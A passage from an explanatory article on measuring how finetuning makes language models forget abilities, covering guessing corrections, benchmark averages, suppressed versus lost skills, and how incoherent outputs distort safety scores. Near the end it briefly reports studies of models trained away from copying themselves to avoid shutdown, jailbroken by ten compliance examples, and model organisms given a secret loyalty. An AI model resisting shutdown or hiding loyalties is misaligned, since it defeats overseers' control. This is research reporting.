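| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low, except on open-ended maths |
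| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner, Intellect-2 | Minimal to high | Minimal to moderate |

Larger models generally forgot less. In the last group, the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture of data, forgot less than the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained mainly on code. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences in this group.

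Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. When the answer options were numbers, OpenCodeReasoner models tended to answer with the number instead of the letter. The coding models often put their answers inside program code, so they initially seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but much of this loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. The adjustment for guessing can't correct for these format changes, and Harmon and colleagues note that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the test only failed to elicit it.

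They conclude that widely used training methods cause far less forgetting than earlier research suggests. This is probably true of the models they tested, but developers check their models before release and are unlikely to publish one that has collapsed. The results may not be as mild for someone who finetunes a model on a narrow dataset. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, for example, finetuning on new facts lowered scores on four benchmarks with written answers by an average of 35 points.

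The peaks in culture and knowledge also need some caution, because Harmon and colleagues sorted the subject areas into nine groups by similarity in their patterns of forgetting. This makes the groups look more different than groups fixed in advance would. Repeating the comparison on new models with the same nine groups would show how much of the contrast remains.

Harmon and colleagues also tested whether merging, which averages the parameters of two models, reduces forgetting. Merging made two of their three finetuned models worse and gave the third small overall gains. Abro and Tahir had more success with a plain average of the models from before and after finetuning, which recovered 76% of the points lost on the benchmarks that finetuning had damaged. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their merges failed because the parameters had changed a lot, and the parameters of Abro and Tahir's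 models had probably changed less.

### Does the adjustment for guessing work?

The adjustment starts from the know-or-guess model with k options per question. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is on average one lucky one, so lucky guesses make up (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1) of all the questions. Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

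flips due to chance = (1 − before)(1 − after)/(k − 1)

They subtract this from the forgetting and set any negative result to zero. The calculation for backward transfer gives the same expression, so they subtract the same amount from both. The difference between forgetting and backward transfer, which is the change in the score, therefore stays the same unless one of the two is set to zero.

Harmon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a four-option test on which the score falls from 80% to 70%, a raw forgetting of 10%. The formula subtracts 0.20 × 0.30/3, or 2%, so the adjusted forgetting is 8%. Both the first version of the paper and the published version give it as "about 6%". This may be a mistake, since 0.20 × 0.30 is 6% before dividing by three.

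In the example, if 10% of the questions are loss flips and the score falls by 10 points, there are no gain flips. Subtracting 2% from each rate gives 8% for loss flips and −2% for gain flips, which is then set to zero. The adjusted figures therefore imply a net loss of 8 points, although the score fell by 10.

A model that guesses would almost certainly have some gain flips, so it helps to work out what the know-or-guess model itself predicts. A score of 80% means that the model doesn't know 26.7% of the answers, and a score of 70% means that it doesn't know 40%. Suppose it has learned nothing, so it has forgotten 13.3% and the rest of its knowledge is unchanged:

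- Of the forgotten 13.3%, three quarters are now wrong, which gives loss flips on 10% of all the questions.
- Of the 26.7% that it never knew, a quarter were right by luck before and three quarters of those are wrong now, which adds 5%.
- Of the same 26.7%, three quarters were wrong before and a quarter of those are right by luck now, which gives gain flips on 5%.

| | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
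|---|---|---|
| Raw flips | 15% | 5% |
| After the adjustment | 13% | 3% |
| True change in knowledge | 13.3% | 0% |

The adjusted forgetting is nearly right, but the model appears to have learned 3% of the answers when it has learned none, because the formula subtracts 2% where luck produced 5%. The formula gives a question that the model guessed correctly the same probability of a wrong answer the second time as any other question, which is 30% here. The actual probability is 75%, because the model still doesn't know the answer. Harmon and colleagues state that their method assumes independent guesses before and after training. The formula also requires the questions that the model doesn't know after training to be unrelated to those it didn't know before, which is rarely true of two versions of the same model.

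The adjusted forgetting was close to the truth because two errors nearly cancelled. The formula removed too few chance flips, but guessing also hid a quarter of the real losses. If a model has neither learned nor forgotten anything, only the first error remains. For example, a model that scores 62.5% before and after, guessing afresh each time, would show 4.7% adjusted forgetting and 4.7% adjusted backward transfer. This is the largest such error possible on a four-option test when the score doesn't change. The error shrinks to zero as the score approaches 25%, where the model knows nothing and the formula is exact.

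The adjustment can also remove too much. Singh's data suggest that compressed models mostly repeat the original model's guesses, so hardly any answers flip by chance. If a finetuned model does the same, the formula subtracts real losses.

These errors are too small to turn low forgetting into high forgetting, so the broad pattern in the table should hold. But an adjusted figure of 3% or 4% could mean no forgetting. A better baseline is the number of answers that change from right to wrong when the original model is run twice. This measures how the model actually guesses, needs no assumption about the number of options, and also works for open-ended questions. A study that already runs every model several times has the data to calculate it.

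### One collapse among nine benchmarks

Abro and Tahir show how much an average over several benchmarks can hide. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on the same nine benchmarks. They counted a change of 3 points or more as damage or improvement, because scores in their set-up drifted by about one point without any training. Finetuning damaged performance on at least one benchmark in 13 of the 14 models.

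The table shows Qwen3.5-4B before finetuning, after finetuning on MedQA (medical exam questions) and after finetuning on WikiQA.

| Benchmark | Before | After MedQA | After WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 1.1 | 94.2 |
| HellaSwag | 50.6 | 87.8 | 85.3 |
| IFEval | 34.6 | 30.3 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 | 53.2 | 26.4 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 75.5 | 79.7 |
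| MNLI | 84.6 | 82.7 | 73.1 |
| TriviaQA | 47.7 | 36.7 | 35.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.5 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| Average | 64.0 | 56.4 | 71.3 |

After the medical finetuning, the model's score on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, while the average across all nine benchmarks fell by only 7.6 points. The average of the other eight rose from 60.4% to 63.3%, so a developer who hadn't tested school maths would have reported a general improvement.

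Over all 14 models and nine benchmarks, 55 results improved, 30 got worse and 41 stayed within 3 points. Abro and Tahir conclude that an average is the wrong way to detect forgetting. Their data support this, but the 55 improvements are weaker evidence for the benefits of finetuning than they seem. Qwen3.5-4B scored only 50.6% on HellaSwag before finetuning, and between 85% and 88% after being finetuned separately on at least six quite different tasks. Its MMLU score also rose from 60.4% to at least 75% in those six cases. The model probably had most of this ability already and learned to give its answers in a form the scoring program could use. These two low starting scores account for at least 12 of the 55 improvements.

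The damage count needs a similar check, since each setting had one training run and nine chances to cross the 3-point line. If a fifth of the answers flipped but no model had really lost any capability, each finetuned model would have about a 17% chance of showing damage on at least one benchmark, given the benchmarks' sizes. Two or three of the 14 models would then show damage by chance. Chance can't explain damage in 13 models or a drop of 92 points, but it could explain some of the smaller drops, especially on MATH-500 and IFEval, which have only about 500 questions each.

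### Questions that the model once got right

To keep gains from cancelling out losses, an evaluator might look only at questions the model answered correctly before finetuning. The *Self-Preservation* paper calls the share of these that the model still answers correctly afterwards "retention". Any test restricted this way counts some lucky answers that the model doesn't repeat as losses.

The bias grows when a question has several chances to enter the test. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 maths problems, by supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning, and saved eight versions of each during training. They counted a question as forgotten if any saved version had answered it correctly and the final one got it wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, 58.7% of OlympiadBench questions were solved by at least one version and 39.7% by the final version.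 The difference, 19.0% of the questions, was "temporally forgotten". Across all the models and three benchmarks, this share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. These are shares of all the questions, although the abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. As shares of the final errors, they would range from 17% to 75%.

The highest figure, 56.1%, comes from GPQA, where the final version scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would get 90% of them right at least once in eight attempts, and 25% right on the last attempt. This measure would therefore count 65% of the questions as forgotten, even though the model had only guessed.

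Ordinary variation between attempts might explain the results on open-ended problems, although guessing doesn't. If each of the eight saved versions has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one will almost always succeed, and the final one will fail half the time. The problem then has about a 50% chance of counting as forgotten, even though the model's ability never changed.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence that the model lost some abilities. They drew 64 answers to each competition problem, either all from the final version or spread over the eight versions, and counted the problems with at least one right answer. Spreading the answers raised the share of problems solved by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024. If all the versions had the same chance of solving each problem, spreading the answers would have made no difference, so some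 earlier versions must have been better at some problems. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain was about six problems, and on AIME 2025 it was about one.

Selection can also make a repair look more successful than it is. Abro and Tahir developed a method that compares the parameters before and after finetuning, keeps the strongest patterns in the change and reverses the rest. On the 30 damaged results, it recovered an average of 80.9% of the lost points. But a result counted as damaged only if its measured drop was at least 3 points, and a drop can reach that size partly through bad luck. Suppose finetuning truly lowers a score by 2 points, but the measured drop is 3.5 because the finetuned model was unlucky in its answers. Another version with the same true loss would score 1.5 points higher on average and seem to have recovered 43% of the damage.

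This can't explain how the repair raised the GSM8K score from 1.1% to 81.6%, but it may have inflated the recovery rate for the mildest damage, since 19 of the 30 drops were 3 to 10 points.

Evaluators can again correct for this by using separate runs for selecting and measuring, whether they select questions or whole benchmarks. For retention, they can report how many of its right answers the original model keeps when it answers the same questions again. If it keeps 94% and the finetuned model keeps 90%, finetuning accounts for about four points of the ten-point loss. For forgetting during training, they can make the equivalent comparison by having the final version answer each question eight times and counting how many of its errors were on questions it sometimes gets right.

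### Averages that count only declines

Another way to stop gains from hiding losses is to count every gain as zero. Shi and colleagues measure forgetting this way, averaging the declines across five benchmarks. Because this method keeps random declines but removes random improvements, noise alone can look like forgetting.

If finetuning has no effect, the measured change on a benchmark roughly follows a bell curve centered on zero. Half of the time the change is a gain, which counts as zero. Over all outcomes, including those zeros, the average decline is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, standard errors. If 20% of the answers on a 500-question benchmark switch between right and wrong, the paired standard error is 2 points, so the benchmark adds a false decline of 0.8 points on average.

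Averaging over more benchmarks doesn't remove this bias. With five such benchmarks, an ordinary average of gains and losses would vary around zero with a standard error of 0.9 points. The average of declines would vary around 0.8 points, and with 50 benchmarks it would usually be even closer to 0.8. The bias also depends on the training method. If one method flips 5% of the answers and another flips 20%, their false declines on the same benchmark are 0.4 and 0.8 points, so the second seems to cause more forgetting even if neither does any harm.

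The bias matters mostly when losses are small. If the true drop equals one standard error, the bias adds only 0.08 standard errors. The results of Shi and colleagues fit this pattern. With ordinary finetuning, their measure, which leaves out gains, shows a decline of 28.1 points, compared with 28.0 when gains are included. With their own method, which has the model rehearse its earlier answers to general instructions, the two figures are 2.4 and about 1.2 points. Leaving out gains doubled the apparent forgetting under their method, though some of those gains may have been real.

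This worked against Shi and colleagues' proposed method. They also repeated the comparison with gains included, and their method still had the best balance of learning and forgetting in all six settings.

The simplest remedy is to report an average that includes both gains and losses. An evaluator who cares only about declines can repeat the random swaps of the permutation test and recalculate the average decline after each round. The typical result is the average decline to expect from noise alone.

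### Worst case or average?

Reporting the largest single drop prevents gains on one benchmark from hiding losses on another. In one experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, the researchers finetuned Qwen3-1.7B on C-STANCE, a Chinese task about recognising opinions, at five learning rates. The table shows score changes, in points, on four benchmarks not used in training, averaged over two seeds.

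| Learning rate | Average change | Worst change | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | −0.10 | −0.49 | 97.0% |
| 0.0000003 | −0.73 | −2.15 | 94.7% |
| 0.000001 | −1.98 | −9.57 | 89.6% |
| 0.000003 | −3.03 | −19.63 | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −28.00 | −63.18 | 32.9% |

The average scores at the third and fourth rates differ by one point, and the model learned the new task about equally well at both. But the worst drop in a single capability is twice as large at the higher rate, and a user of that capability would notice. A developer who looked only at the average might treat the two rates as nearly equivalent.

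The worst result is the one most likely to be exaggerated by chance. If the model's true ability hasn't changed and all the benchmarks are equally noisy, the largest of four drops averages about 1.0 standard errors, the largest of nine about 1.5 and the largest of 100 about 2.5. With 100 subject areas of 100 questions each, and 20% of answers switching between right and wrong, the worst area would appear to lose about 11 points.

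This affects another result in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*. When rehearsal of older tasks replaced some of Qwen3-4B's medical training examples, the worst change on four benchmarks improved from −1.56 to −0.68 points. With 512 questions per benchmark and 7.2% flips, the worst of four changes would average about −1.2 points if finetuning did no harm. Both figures are therefore compatible with no damage, so the experiment can't show that rehearsal helped. The drops of almost 10 and 20 points in the table are far too large to be due to chance.

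Interpreting the worst drop across several benchmarks requires an allowance for multiple comparisons, which the largest-drop test provides. The worst drop also depends on which benchmarks the evaluator ran, because adding another can only leave it unchanged or make it larger. Worst drops from studies that used different benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable. An average also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since a set with three knowledge tests and one maths test gives knowledge three times the weight of maths.

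A decision about releasing a model should usually give more weight to the worst result than to the average, because good results on eight benchmarks don't help someone who needs the capability measured by the ninth. The average is better for finding which training method does less damage overall. If nine benchmarks are independent and equally noisy, their average has a third of the standard error of a single benchmark, so it can detect differences that no single score would show. A developer who knows how people use the model can also weight the benchmarks by use, as long as nobody adjusts the weights after seeing the scores.

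## Has the model lost the ability or stopped showing it?

If a drop in score remains after all the checks so far, finetuning may have destroyed the ability or only suppressed it. The score doesn't distinguish the two, because it reflects only what the model wrote. A model that can no longer divide and one that now answers without working through the problem can both get the café's egg order wrong.

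Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model keeps an ability but stops showing it. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all of them right if the retraining began at step 150, and 96% if it began at the end of the final stage. Because the people were invented, the model could not have learned the test answers from the retraining questions, so it must have still known them.

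In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost. They also point out that psychologists have long distinguished what people have stored in memory from what they can access.

### When a model imitates another model's answers

Off-model finetuning trains one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher). In May 2026, researchers reported on the forum LessWrong that this often makes the student worse at tasks unrelated to the training data. They used low-rank adapters to train students from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on teachers' answers to everyday chat requests. They tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

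MMLU and IFEval scores mostly held up, but some students did much worse on MATH-500 and on a set of olympiad problems. The maths problems usually need long reasoning, while an MMLU answer is a single letter. Scores also fell more on the harder levels of MATH-500, so the damage seems to affect long reasoning most. However, 200 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points on MMLU.

The researchers considered four explanations. The first is that the student imitates a weaker teacher's mistakes. But Qwen students also got worse when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models. Across all the teacher-student pairs, the fitted trend predicted substantial damage even when the teacher was as good as the student.

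The second explanation is that training on text to which the student assigns low probability changes its parameters erratically. But the improbability of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted the damage, and training on lists of three-digit numbers, which were even less predictable than the teacher's answers, did much less harm.

The third possibility is that finetuning acts like random noise on the parameters. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of their own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. The students did worse on the benchmarks when the prompt specified mode B but not when it specified mode A. The same parameters produced both results, so the students could still solve the problems. This is strong evidence against general damage in these students, but training on their own answers may have protected them. Students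 trained only on the teacher's answers could have been damaged more.

The researchers tentatively favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Qwen models normally set out their work with headings and mathematical notation, but they stopped after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. If style is the problem, restoring the old style should restore the scores.

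The models had usually stopped showing the ability rather than lost it. The researchers took student models that had learned from Llama 3.1 8B and trained them on a few chat answers that the students had written before the off-model finetuning. Most quickly regained their original performance, even though the chat requests were unrelated to the benchmarks.

In another test, a finetuned Qwen student continued solutions from openings written by the original Qwen model. These openings would help almost any model, because they may contain part of the solution. But the finetuned student improved much faster than Llama models given the same openings, which suggests that it was returning to a familiar way of reasoning.

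Three other results fit this explanation. Qwen3 models that can reason before answering did less badly when the researchers trained them only on final answers, with reasoning switched off, and then switched it on for the test. Students trained on their own answers rewritten in the style of a pirate lost little except on IFEval, so a strange style alone is not enough to cause the damage. Some students also did less badly if their training prompts already contained examples of the teacher's answers, so that training did less to make the teacher's style permanent. This worked fairly well for the largest Qwen model and DeepSeek, but less well for Llama 3.3 70B and the smallest Qwen model.

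The model may still have lost some of its ability. When the researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap between it and the original model narrowed but did not close. Reinforcement learning did not consistently restore the lost performance either.

Low-rank adapters leave the original parameters unchanged, which could make recovery unusually easy. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, this time finetuning all the weights. The Qwen students again recovered fully after training on their own earlier answers, but Llama 3.3 70B recovered only partly. It also did worse in both modes of the two-mode experiment. The researchers suggest that it had trouble telling the teacher's answers from its own, since the teacher was a smaller Llama model, but they don't know why this would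 matter only in full-weight training. Llama 3.3 70B may have permanently lost some ability, or it may have needed different retraining.

### What each test can show

| Test | What a recovery suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | A better prompt is enough to bring out the ability | The examples may give away part of the answer |
| Starting the answer in the old style | The model can still reason as it used to | The opening may contain part of the solution |
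| Many attempts per question | The model can still produce the right answer | Lucky guesses accumulate |
| Brief retraining on unrelated data | The model kept the ability through finetuning | The data may teach some of the skill |
| Correcting the output probabilities | A general preference for certain tokens was hiding the ability | The correction can also help a model with real damage |

The easiest test is to add worked examples to the prompt. With four examples, Chen and colleagues' medical model correctly answered 90% of the trivia questions it had started to fail. If the examples concern other facts, they can't supply the missing answers, so such a recovery is good evidence that the model hadn't lost that knowledge.

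A failed prompt test is much weaker evidence that an ability is gone, as Sheikh (2026) found in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*. Sheikh took a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved about 95% of 221 competition maths problems and trained two copies on correct solutions the model had written. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. Both still solved about 95% of the problems. Sheikh then trained each copy for 20 updates on everyday instructions, at three times the original learning rate (the size of each training step).

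Both copies no longer reasoned before answering when left to answer freely, and they solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Sheikh then started each answer with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The copy that had seen each solution once returned to 94.7%, so it had lost only the habit of reasoning. The copy trained on repeated solutions reached 59.3%. It often stopped early, and adding the word "Wait" each time recovered only 41% of its extra loss compared with the other copy.

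This counted as a real loss of competence by a criterion Sheikh had set in advance. But retraining for five updates on 160 correct solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap between the two copies. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the ability.

Giving the model many attempts shows whether it can still find the right answer at all. If its chance of solving a problem is p, its chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is:

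1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose finetuning lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 50% to 5%, a gap of 45 points. With 64 attempts, the original model almost always succeeds at least once, and the finetuned model does so 96% of the time. The gap shrinks to about 4 points. The finetuned model can still solve the problem, but a user who asks once will usually get a wrong answer. This test also needs questions whose answers are hard to guess.

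### Correcting the output probabilities

Finetuning might make a model worse just by giving it a general preference for certain tokens or making it too confident. Yang (*Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, 2026) tested whether a fixed correction could undo this in 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, the second model was the first after instruction training or further training on maths or code. Yang measured forgetting as the increase in loss on a million tokens of ordinary web text. Loss is higher when a model gives the actual next token a lower probability.

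The correction gives each common token a fixed bonus or penalty and adjusts the model's overall confidence through a single number, the temperature. Fitting a correction to a kind of text can improve any model's predictions on it, including the original's. Yang therefore fitted one to each model and compared the gaps between them:

recovered share = 1 − (gap after correction)/(gap before correction)

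Token bonuses and penalties alone recovered less than 10% of the loss in every pair. Adding the temperature raised the best result to 36%, for the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B. Two Qwen models with extra maths training had the largest losses, and the correction recovered about 1% of those losses.

These figures are weak evidence of how much ability survived. When Yang damaged a small simulated model with random noise, the correction still recovered 29% of the loss, so a partial recovery doesn't show that the problem was superficial. A low figure doesn't show that the ability is gone either, because a fixed correction can't restore a habit such as reasoning before answering. Changing the temperature alone wouldn't change a score from greedy decoding, because it never changes which token is most probable.

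If a correction restores a model's answers, it is stronger evidence that the model kept the knowledge when the correction can't contain that knowledge itself. Palit and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented people, then finetuned it on facts about new people, after which it failed on many of the old facts. For each kind of question, such as a person's hometown, they calculated the average change in the model's output scores after finetuning. When they subtracted this average from the scores for every old person, the model again recalled almost all the facts. The correction for each kind of question was the same for everyone, so it could not have supplied facts about individual people.

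### Could retraining have taught the skill again?

The main objection to retraining tests is that retraining may teach the model the skill again. If a model's maths score rises after retraining on maths problems, you can't tell from the score alone whether the model still had the ability or relearned it.

One control is to retrain the model on data that can't teach the skill. Sheikh retrained the same damaged copy on the original model's answers to chat requests. These answers showed it how to reason before answering but contained almost no maths. After 20 updates, this too had closed 98% of the gap. Zheng and colleagues' separate halves serve the same purpose for facts.

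Another control is to use very few examples. Sheikh's 160 solutions look like too few to teach competition maths from nothing. In a rough comparison, Sheikh trained the same Qwen model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit. The model originally got 0.2% right, and after training on 4,480 worked solutions it still got only 66.3% right.

But recovery after training on a few examples is not convincing evidence that the model kept the ability if the behaviour is easy to learn. Zheng and colleagues finetuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that made it obey every request, and its score for resisting harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. They treat this as recovery, but a model with no earlier safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

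The direct test is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill. If that model improves as much as the finetuned model, the recovery is no evidence that the finetuned model had kept any of the skill. If it improves less, its improvement shows roughly how much the retraining data can teach.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether almost any further training would help, using a Qwen model that did worse on GPQA after training on answers written by Claude. Mixing in the Qwen model's own answers to general requests prevented most of the loss, but mixing in another Claude model's answers to the same requests did not, so the benefit depended on who had written the answers. GPQA scores also recovered when they added the Qwen model's own answers after the loss had occurred.

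An evaluator who retrains the finetuned model should retrain the original model in the same way, since the retraining might improve both. Suppose the original scores 80% and the finetuned model 50%, and after the same retraining they score 82% and 76%. Retraining has shrunk the gap from 30 points to 6, a reduction of 80%. If the retraining data could not have taught the skill, at least 80% of the drop was suppression. The remaining 6 points may be a real loss, or different retraining might recover them too.

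### Suppression is fast and erosion is slow

Suppression and real loss can happen in the same training run, at different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which several rules can express the same underlying symbol, then finetuned them on sequences that used only half of the rules.

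The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their own output, where the share of these rules fell from about 50% to nearly zero. But when a prompt contained the deleted rules, the models could still use them to predict what came next. Their internal activity also remained nearly the same whether a prompt used a deleted rule or a kept one with the same meaning. This predictive ability and the similarity in internal activity faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

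Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how parameter changes add up. During suppression, while the model is learning to avoid the deleted rules, training pushes its parameters steadily in one direction, so in t steps at learning rate η a parameter moves a distance proportional to ηt. During erosion, which comes later, the changes are mostly random and partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for erosion. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps and erosion takes a hundred times as many. Their measurements at three learning rates matched this prediction.

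They found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then finetuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal processing of French deteriorated only after that. When they reintroduced French before this deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, but when they waited until afterwards, it relearned French much less well. This helps answer the objection about retraining, because training on French again can't by itself explain why the same model recovered so much faster at the earlier stage.

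These models were small, and their finetuning data was always a narrower version of what they had already learned. In tests on two existing Qwen coding models, Luo and colleagues saw the same separation only in some cases. The number of steps before real loss begins will probably differ greatly for other models and data.

An ability can return while finetuning continues. Palit and colleagues finetuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of well-known facts that it had gotten right before. Recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned many new ones, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The finetuning data did not include the old facts. An evaluator who tested only one checkpoint could have measured recall at its lowest point.

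They traced the collapse in the controlled models to a shift that finetuning applied to all the old facts at once. The shift favoured the kind of answer in the new data, and it partly reversed once the model had learned the new facts individually. When they finetuned OLMo on facts about real products instead, its recall of the old facts never recovered by itself. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shift probably remained useful.

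To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues removed the largest pattern of change from each of OLMo's weight updates. This restored most of the old facts, even after finetuning on products, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the ordinary finetuned model did when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

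### When the difference matters

Someone who uses the finetuned model as it is will get fewer right answers to maths problems whatever caused the drop, even if 160 training examples would fix it. The score under ordinary prompts is therefore the relevant one for deciding whether to release that version. The cause matters more to users who can write their own prompts, because adding worked examples to the prompt may be enough to restore the ability.

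The distinction matters most to developers, because a suppressed ability can take little training to restore. They can retrain the model briefly on its own answers from before finetuning, or mix some of those answers into the finetuning data from the start. If the ability is gone, they may have to teach it again or return to the original model. For someone who wants a dangerous ability removed, suppression is a risk because others could restore the ability.

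Repairing a model can also undo the intended effect of the finetuning. De la Fuente and Conmy finetuned a Qwen model on answers written by Claude to make it less willing to harm people or copy itself to avoid being shut down. When they later trained it on its own ordinary answers, its GPQA score recovered, but at the worst point it had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour. A version that had first been trained on documents about the intended values lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. In a separate run, they mixed the model's own answers into the finetuning from the start, and the model kept both the better behaviour and most of its GPQA score.

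## What goes wrong when safety studies measure capability?

Safety researchers often finetune a model to change its behaviour and then test whether the change worked. If the finetuning also damaged the model, the test results can be misleading. The model can look safe because it writes nonsense, which doesn't help someone planning a crime. It can also look misaligned if it gives alarming answers because it is confused about what it is and what users want.

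### One-letter answers to dangerous questions

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four Llama and Qwen models finetuned on five harmless datasets. Each pairing of model and dataset was trained with four adapter settings and tested after each of five passes through the data. The safety test had 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 labelled whether each answer was unsafe, and a second judge, from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, labelled whether the model had complied with the request.

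Two of the datasets have very short training answers. ARC, a set of school science questions, uses single letters, and BoolQ uses "True" or "False". Models finetuned on these datasets often answered the safety requests in the same way. For example, when a user claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence, the finetuned Llama model replied "FALSE", which Llama Guard marked as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues call such responses "largely incoherent" but don't report what share of all outputs were like this.

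The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. For each finetuned model, the answers come from the version with the highest accuracy on the finetuning task.

| Model | Before | After GSM8K | After ARC | After BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

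Qwen 4B appears to become much more dangerous after training on ARC's science questions and much safer after training on BoolQ's true-or-false questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety after the ARC training. Lost capability could also explain the drop in unsafe replies after BoolQ, if Llama Guard labelled most one-word replies harmless. But the rate of unsafe replies also fell after GSM8K, which teaches full worked solutions, so some of the improvement may be real.

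A short calculation shows how much the judge's reaction to nonsense can matter. Suppose a share s of the answers is incoherent and the judge marks a share j of those as unsafe. If a share h of the coherent answers is unsafe, then:

measured harm rate = (1 − s) × h + s × j

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are incoherent and 27% of the rest are unsafe. A judge that marks half of the incoherent answers as unsafe reports a harm rate of 48%, while a judge that marks 2% of them reports 4.5% for the same model. Almost all of the difference comes from how the judges treat incoherent answers.

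Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that it is more appropriate to count incoherent answers as safe. The answers themselves are harmless, since the letter C can't help anyone commit a crime. But counting them as safe in the example would give a harm rate of 2.7%, which makes a broken model look ten times safer than a working one. A user who got the model to write more than one letter, perhaps by asking for a full paragraph, might still get harmful help. It is better to report harmful, harmless and incoherent answers as three separate shares.

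They recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, here GPT-2, predicts the text. Measuring it takes little compute and would have exposed the problem with ARC, but it can miss other kinds of damage. For example, a model that repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit produces very predictable text, which has low perplexity, so someone still needs to read a sample of the answers.

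Incoherent answers can also make a method for preserving safety look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts a finetuned adapter to preserve the effects of the model's earlier safety training. On ARC, it cut Qwen 4B's harm rate from 48.7% to 4.5% and lowered accuracy by only two points. But it also made the answers more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain came from making them readable to the judge.

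### Results that depend on the benchmark and the judge

Even when a finetuned model answers coherently, conclusions about its safety can depend on the choice of test. After finetuning on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench's requests but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, though Llama Guard scored the answers to both. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues finetuned Llama 1B on general instructions, the harm rate fell between the first and fifth passes over the data, while the compliance rate rose.

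The two judges don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless information. The judges' scores agreed more closely for the larger models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' answers were less coherent and so harder to judge.

Harm rates generally rose during the first two passes through the finetuning data and then fell, so a study that stopped training early would tend to report more damage to safety. One proposal is to choose the training settings and stopping point by accuracy on the finetuning task. This prevents researchers from picking the version with the most convenient safety score, and it resembles what a developer would do. It doesn't settle which safety benchmark to rely on, so a study should name its main benchmark and its judge in advance and report results from the others too.

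### Damaged model organisms

Safety researchers also train models to have a known flaw, such as a secret loyalty, to study the flaw or test whether auditors find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use. A model organism is a poor stand-in for a real system if the training that added the flaw also damaged the model in other ways.

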